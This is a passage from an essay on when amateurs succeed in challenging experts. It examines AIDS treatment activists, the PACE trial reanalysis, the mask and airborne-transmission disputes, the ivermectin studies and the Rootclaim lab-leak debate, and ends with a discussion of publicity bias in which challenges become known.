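In the late 1980s, people with AIDS in the United States were dying while researchers tested possible drugs slowly and under strict rules. Some of them joined groups such as ACT UP and learned virology and trial design. Few had scientific training when they began. McKenna retells their story in *Doing Your Own (Patient Activist) Research*, drawing on a history by the sociologist Steven Epstein. The groups spent years training their members, holding events much like academic conferences and finding allies among professional researchers.

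The activists concentrated on how researchers ran the trials. The researchers wanted patients to meet strict entry conditions and not to know whether they were taking the drug or a placebo. The activists knew people in the trials, so they knew that some patients lied about their health to get in and that some who found out they were on the placebo got the drug elsewhere.

Patients in the placebo group who secretly take the drug can badly distort a trial. Suppose a drug cuts deaths over a year from 40% to 20%. If a quarter of the placebo group secretly take it, deaths in that group fall to 35%, and the drug appears to save 15 patients in 100 when it saves 20. The activists therefore had a scientific objection to the trials as well as a moral one. Some of them gained seats on government committees, and researchers changed how they designed trials.

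McKenna uses this case against Levy, who advises laypeople to read in order to understand and mostly to leave the search for new truths to experts. The AIDS activists both understood the science and improved it. McKenna borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with a field's researchers, and contributory expertise, the ability to add to the field's knowledge. At least some of the activists had both, but by then they were no longer novices about AIDS trials.

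McKenna gives three more examples. British women injured by radiotherapy for breast cancer collected data showing that severe damage clustered in certain hospitals and years, which suggested that the treatment, rather than the patients' sensitivity, was at fault. A French association of families affected by muscular dystrophy documented how the disease progressed and helped direct research on it. People with type 1 diabetes, and parents of children who had it, built software to track blood sugar and deliver insulin automatically. The diabetes group had an unusual advantage because users can see within hours whether their blood sugar is under control.

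### Patients and the PACE trial

PACE was a British trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, an illness that can leave people unable to work or even get out of bed. Its 641 patients received specialist medical care, either alone or with one of three therapies. In 2011 the researchers reported that two of these therapies, cognitive behavioural therapy and gradually increasing exercise, produced moderate improvement. In 2013 they reported that 22% of each of those two groups had recovered, compared with 7% of those who received medical care alone.

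Many patients believed that exercise had made them worse, and some read the papers closely. They noticed that the researchers had relaxed the definition of recovery after publishing their plan. The plan had required, among other things, a physical function score of at least 85 out of 100, but the final paper required only 60. Patients could enter the trial with a score of 65, so someone could get worse and still meet that part of the definition.

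In 2014, Alem Matthees, an Australian patient, made a freedom of information request for data from the PACE trial, which tested treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome. Queen Mary University of London fought the request until a tribunal ordered it to release the data in 2016. Matthees and two other patients then reanalysed the data with Carolyn Wilshire, a psychologist in New Zealand. Under the trial's original definition of recovery, 7% of patients recovered with cognitive behavioural therapy, 4% with exercise and 3% with medical care alone. These differences could have been due to chance.

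The trial's researchers defended their revised definition, pointing out that there is no agreed measure of recovery. They also reanalysed improvement, which is easier to achieve than recovery, under their original rules. About 20% of patients improved with either therapy, compared with 10% of those who had medical care alone. The patients who challenged the trial therefore showed that the recovery figures depended on the relaxed definition, but not that the therapies had no effect.

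In 2021 the body that writes England's treatment guidelines stopped recommending programmes of steadily increasing exercise for the illness. Several medical colleges objected, and specialists still disagree. The patients' work probably contributed to the change, though the guideline panel also reviewed many other studies.

### What McKenna's defence covers

McKenna defends what he calls research collectives, rather than people who read alone. These groups work outside universities but train their members, divide up the work and have rules for discussing it. He agrees with Ballantyne and colleagues that a researcher needs this kind of support, and argues that patients can sometimes build it for themselves.

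He also acknowledges that the best-known AIDS activists tended to be white, male and highly educated, and that a gap opened between those who had mastered the science and those who hadn't. The patients who used the home-made insulin systems lacked medical credentials, but they were hardly typical of the public either. In a survey of these users, 83% of the adults had a degree and 26% had a background in information technology.

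A bigger weakness is that McKenna chose groups already known for doing useful work. ACT UP San Francisco, a chapter that broke with the rest of the movement, came to deny that HIV causes AIDS and told people to refuse the drugs. Some of its leading members later died of AIDS-related illnesses. The chapter also met regularly, published its views and had the support of an expert, the virologist Peter Duesberg, a member of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences. An outsider comparing it with the rest of the movement in the 1990s might have had trouble telling from their structure which to believe, but could have asked what most AIDS researchers thought of each.

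### Masks and airborne spread

In February and March 2020, American health officials and the World Health Organization (WHO) advised healthy people not to wear masks against COVID-19. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist, objected in the *New York Times* on 17 March. She pointed out that officials said masks wouldn't protect the public but also that health workers urgently needed them, a tension anyone could spot without knowing virology. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, began campaigning for masks the same month, and later published a review of the evidence with Tufekci and a large team that included medical researchers. American officials changed their advice on 3 April, and the WHO did so in June.

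The officials had reasons to change their advice on masks besides the critics' arguments, including new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Later trials found smaller benefits than some campaigners had hoped. In a trial covering about 340,000 people in Bangladesh, villages where researchers promoted masks had about 9% fewer confirmed cases with symptoms. Mask-wearing there rose only from 13% to 42%, so the effect of everyone wearing a mask could be larger. A smaller Danish trial was inconclusive. The outsiders were right that officials had been too confident, but that doesn't show that masks work very well.

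The dispute about how COVID-19 spreads was mostly between two kinds of expert. On 28 March 2020 the WHO announced that the disease was not airborne. Its advisers on infection control believed that the virus spread mainly in droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two. Physicists and engineers who study fine particles thought that the virus could also float across a room, and in July, 239 scientists supported an open letter saying so. The WHO came to accept this during 2021.

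Part of the case against the WHO came from checking the source of a number in medical guidance, which treated particles larger than 5 micrometres as droplets that fall quickly. Katherine Randall, a graduate student who studied rhetoric, traced the figure back through decades of publications with the engineer Linsey Marr and other scientists. They concluded that earlier writers had confused the size below which particles reach deep into the lungs, roughly 5 micrometres, with the size below which they can stay in the air, which is many times larger. Randall could follow the citations without being a physicist, but she needed physicists to explain what the number should be.

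A layperson who said in mid-2020 that the coronavirus was airborne sided with specialists in airborne particles against those in infection control. The hard part was recognizing that the question was at least partly about physics, as in Lewis's example of the atomic bomb.

### Ivermectin

Ivermectin is a cheap drug that kills parasitic worms. In 2020 and 2021, several small trials seemed to show that it also saved the lives of people with COVID-19. Some doctors promoted it, while most health agencies said the evidence was too weak.

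One of the studies most favourable to ivermectin as a treatment for COVID-19 came from Egypt. Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, read it for a course assignment and noticed that parts of the text seemed to come from other publications. The researchers had posted their data online in a locked file, which he opened by guessing the password, 1234. According to the file, some patients had died before the study began. Nick Brown helped him analyse the data and found groups of patients whose records were almost identical. The website hosting the study withdrew it in July 2021. Once the study was excluded, reviews that had combined it with other trials were much less favourable to the drug.

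That November Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed about 30 studies that an anonymous website had listed in support of ivermectin. After he excluded those that seemed fraudulent or badly designed, the remaining 11 still slightly favoured the drug. He suggested that ivermectin might have saved some patients by killing parasitic worms, an idea that a physician, Avi Bitterman, had already been working on. Many patients in some countries have worms, which can become deadly when doctors treat COVID-19 with steroids. Alexander concluded that the drug probably did little or nothing against COVID-19 itself.

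Larger trials supported Alexander's conclusion about ivermectin. One with 1,358 patients in Brazil, published in 2022, found no significant reduction in hospital care. His review contained mistakes, however, such as combining the studies with an unsuitable statistical test. He corrected some of them after long criticism from Alexandros Marinos, who supported further research on the drug.

In February 2023 Alexander argued with Christopher Kavanagh, an academic who co-hosts a podcast about online gurus. Kavanagh had complained that Alexander was too charitable towards the drug's promoters. Alexander took this to mean that amateurs shouldn't examine such claims at all, and called the attitude "fideism", belief based on faith instead of reason. He recalled that when he was drawn to theories about Atlantis in his youth, experts mostly mocked them and seldom explained what was wrong with them.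 Kavanagh answered that he had nothing against checking studies, but that a reviewer should also consider how a movement behaves, for instance whether its members dismiss every unfavourable result as corrupt. Alexander then wrote a friendlier second post, in which he conceded that he had misread Kavanagh.

They disagreed less than it first seemed, and each was right about a different reader. Someone who only wants to know whether to take ivermectin can rely on a health agency, but a reader who has already seen a list of 30 favourable studies may need an explanation of why they are misleading, which Alexander gave.

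But his review is a poor model for most amateurs. He had a medical degree, and he relied on Lawrence and others to identify the fraudulent studies. A layperson who copied his method but stopped after removing the bad studies would have had 11 left, which leaned towards ivermectin, and might have concluded that it worked. Kavanagh's advice would have helped that person, because the list of studies came from a website that promoted the drug.

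### The Rootclaim debate

Rootclaim, a project founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, calculates probabilities for disputed events. It had concluded that the virus behind COVID-19 most likely escaped from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to debate anyone for $100,000. Peter Miller, who had no training in virology but had studied the question in great detail, accepted and argued that the virus had spread naturally from animals. They debated for about 15 hours. The two judges they had agreed on, one trained in microbiology and the other in applied mathematics, both decided for Miller in February 2024.

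Miller argued, among other things, that the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals. Wilf argued that a natural outbreak was very unlikely to begin in a city with a laboratory that studied similar viruses. Rootclaim kept its position after losing and complained that the format rewarded memory and quick replies.

Blanchard uses this question as his example of amateurs reciting experts' arguments to each other. Miller did no laboratory work, but he did more than recite, because he had to answer objections in front of judges who could follow the science. But one debate with two judges is weak evidence about the virus's origin. In a survey published the same month, 168 experts on average put the chance of a natural origin at 77%. In a few minutes, a layperson could have learned from this survey what most experts thought.

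The debate also shows how widely amateurs' calculations can vary. Alexander compared the odds that six people, including the debaters and judges, had calculated from much the same evidence. The highest and lowest differed by a factor of more than 10²⁰. At least some of them were far too confident in their numbers, even though all six had spent many hours on the subject.

### What the successful cases have in common

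| Case | Time spent | What they examined | Expert help | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Weeks before asking for help, then over a year | Whether borrowed equations applied | A physicist and a psychologist | Journal withdrew part of the paper |
| AIDS treatment activists | Years | How patients behaved in trials | Sympathetic researchers | Researchers changed their trials |
| ACT UP San Francisco | Years | Whether HIV causes AIDS | A prominent virologist | They were wrong |
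| PACE patients | Years | Whether recovery rates survived the original definition | A psychologist | Recovery rates fell sharply |
| Lawrence | Began as a course assignment | Whether a data file matched its paper | Brown and other data analysts | Website withdrew the study |
| Wilf | Years, on and off | Where a virus came from | A biotechnology entrepreneur in one session | Lost the debate |
| Miller | Long preparation and 15 hours of debate | Where a virus came from | Little formal help | Won the debate |

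The amount of time spent on research doesn't distinguish the amateurs who were right from those who were wrong. Members of ACT UP San Francisco spent years on their subject, and Linus Pauling spent years on vitamin C, but they all became more committed to a mistake. Lawrence needed much less time because he was checking whether a spreadsheet matched a paper.

The kind of claim seems to matter more. Brown, Lawrence and the PACE patients each examined something narrow that other people could check within days. An amateur has to weigh a large body of evidence to decide whether HIV causes AIDS or whether a vaccine causes a nerve disorder, and nobody can confirm the conclusion by repeating one calculation. Miller did well on a broad question, but he was defending the view most experts already held.

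Expert allies helped the amateurs in nearly every success, but some amateurs who failed had them too. An ally is most useful if they know the exact subject in dispute and are willing to say that the amateur is wrong. Sokal could have found an error in Brown's two pages and told him so. Activists who sought out Duesberg because he already doubted that HIV causes AIDS were unlikely to be corrected by him.

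### The challenges nobody hears about

Sokal would hardly have given a lecture about a student whose mathematical objections were mistaken. Professors get many messages from people who think they have refuted a famous theory, and they seldom publish the wrong ones, so the few senders who were right are the ones who become well known.

Differences in publicity can make amateurs seem right far more often than they are. Suppose 1,000 amateurs challenge the experts and 20 of them are right. If half of those 20 become well known, but only 1% of the other 980 do, the public will hear of about ten successes and ten failures. A reader who knows all these stories may think an amateur has an even chance of being right, when the true figure is 2%.

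Some correct challenges also go unrecorded. Few people noticed Navas's critique of the positivity ratio, and Brown's might also have failed if the journal had not reversed its first decision. McKenna thinks the women injured by radiotherapy had less influence than the AIDS activists because doctors didn't listen to them, not because the women knew less. Counting only famous successes therefore misses some amateurs who were right, but it probably misses far more who were wrong.

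Estimating how often amateurs succeed requires a record of their failures. The academy in Göttingen happened to create one when it offered a large prize in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The academy received 621 attempts in the first year and thousands over the following decades, many of them from amateurs. None was correct until Andrew Wiles, a professional mathematician, proved the theorem in the 1990s. The odds for other challenges should be better, because proving a famous theorem is much harder than finding a mistake in a paper, and the money must have attracted some hopeless entries.

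The GRIM study offers a more encouraging record for amateurs, because Brown and Heathers reported how many articles passed as well as how many failed. About half of the articles they could test contained an apparently impossible average. Someone who carefully runs this one check has a good chance of finding an error, though usually not one that changes a paper's conclusion. To learn how often amateurs' broader challenges are right, researchers could record the objections before anyone knows the answer and check them ten years later.
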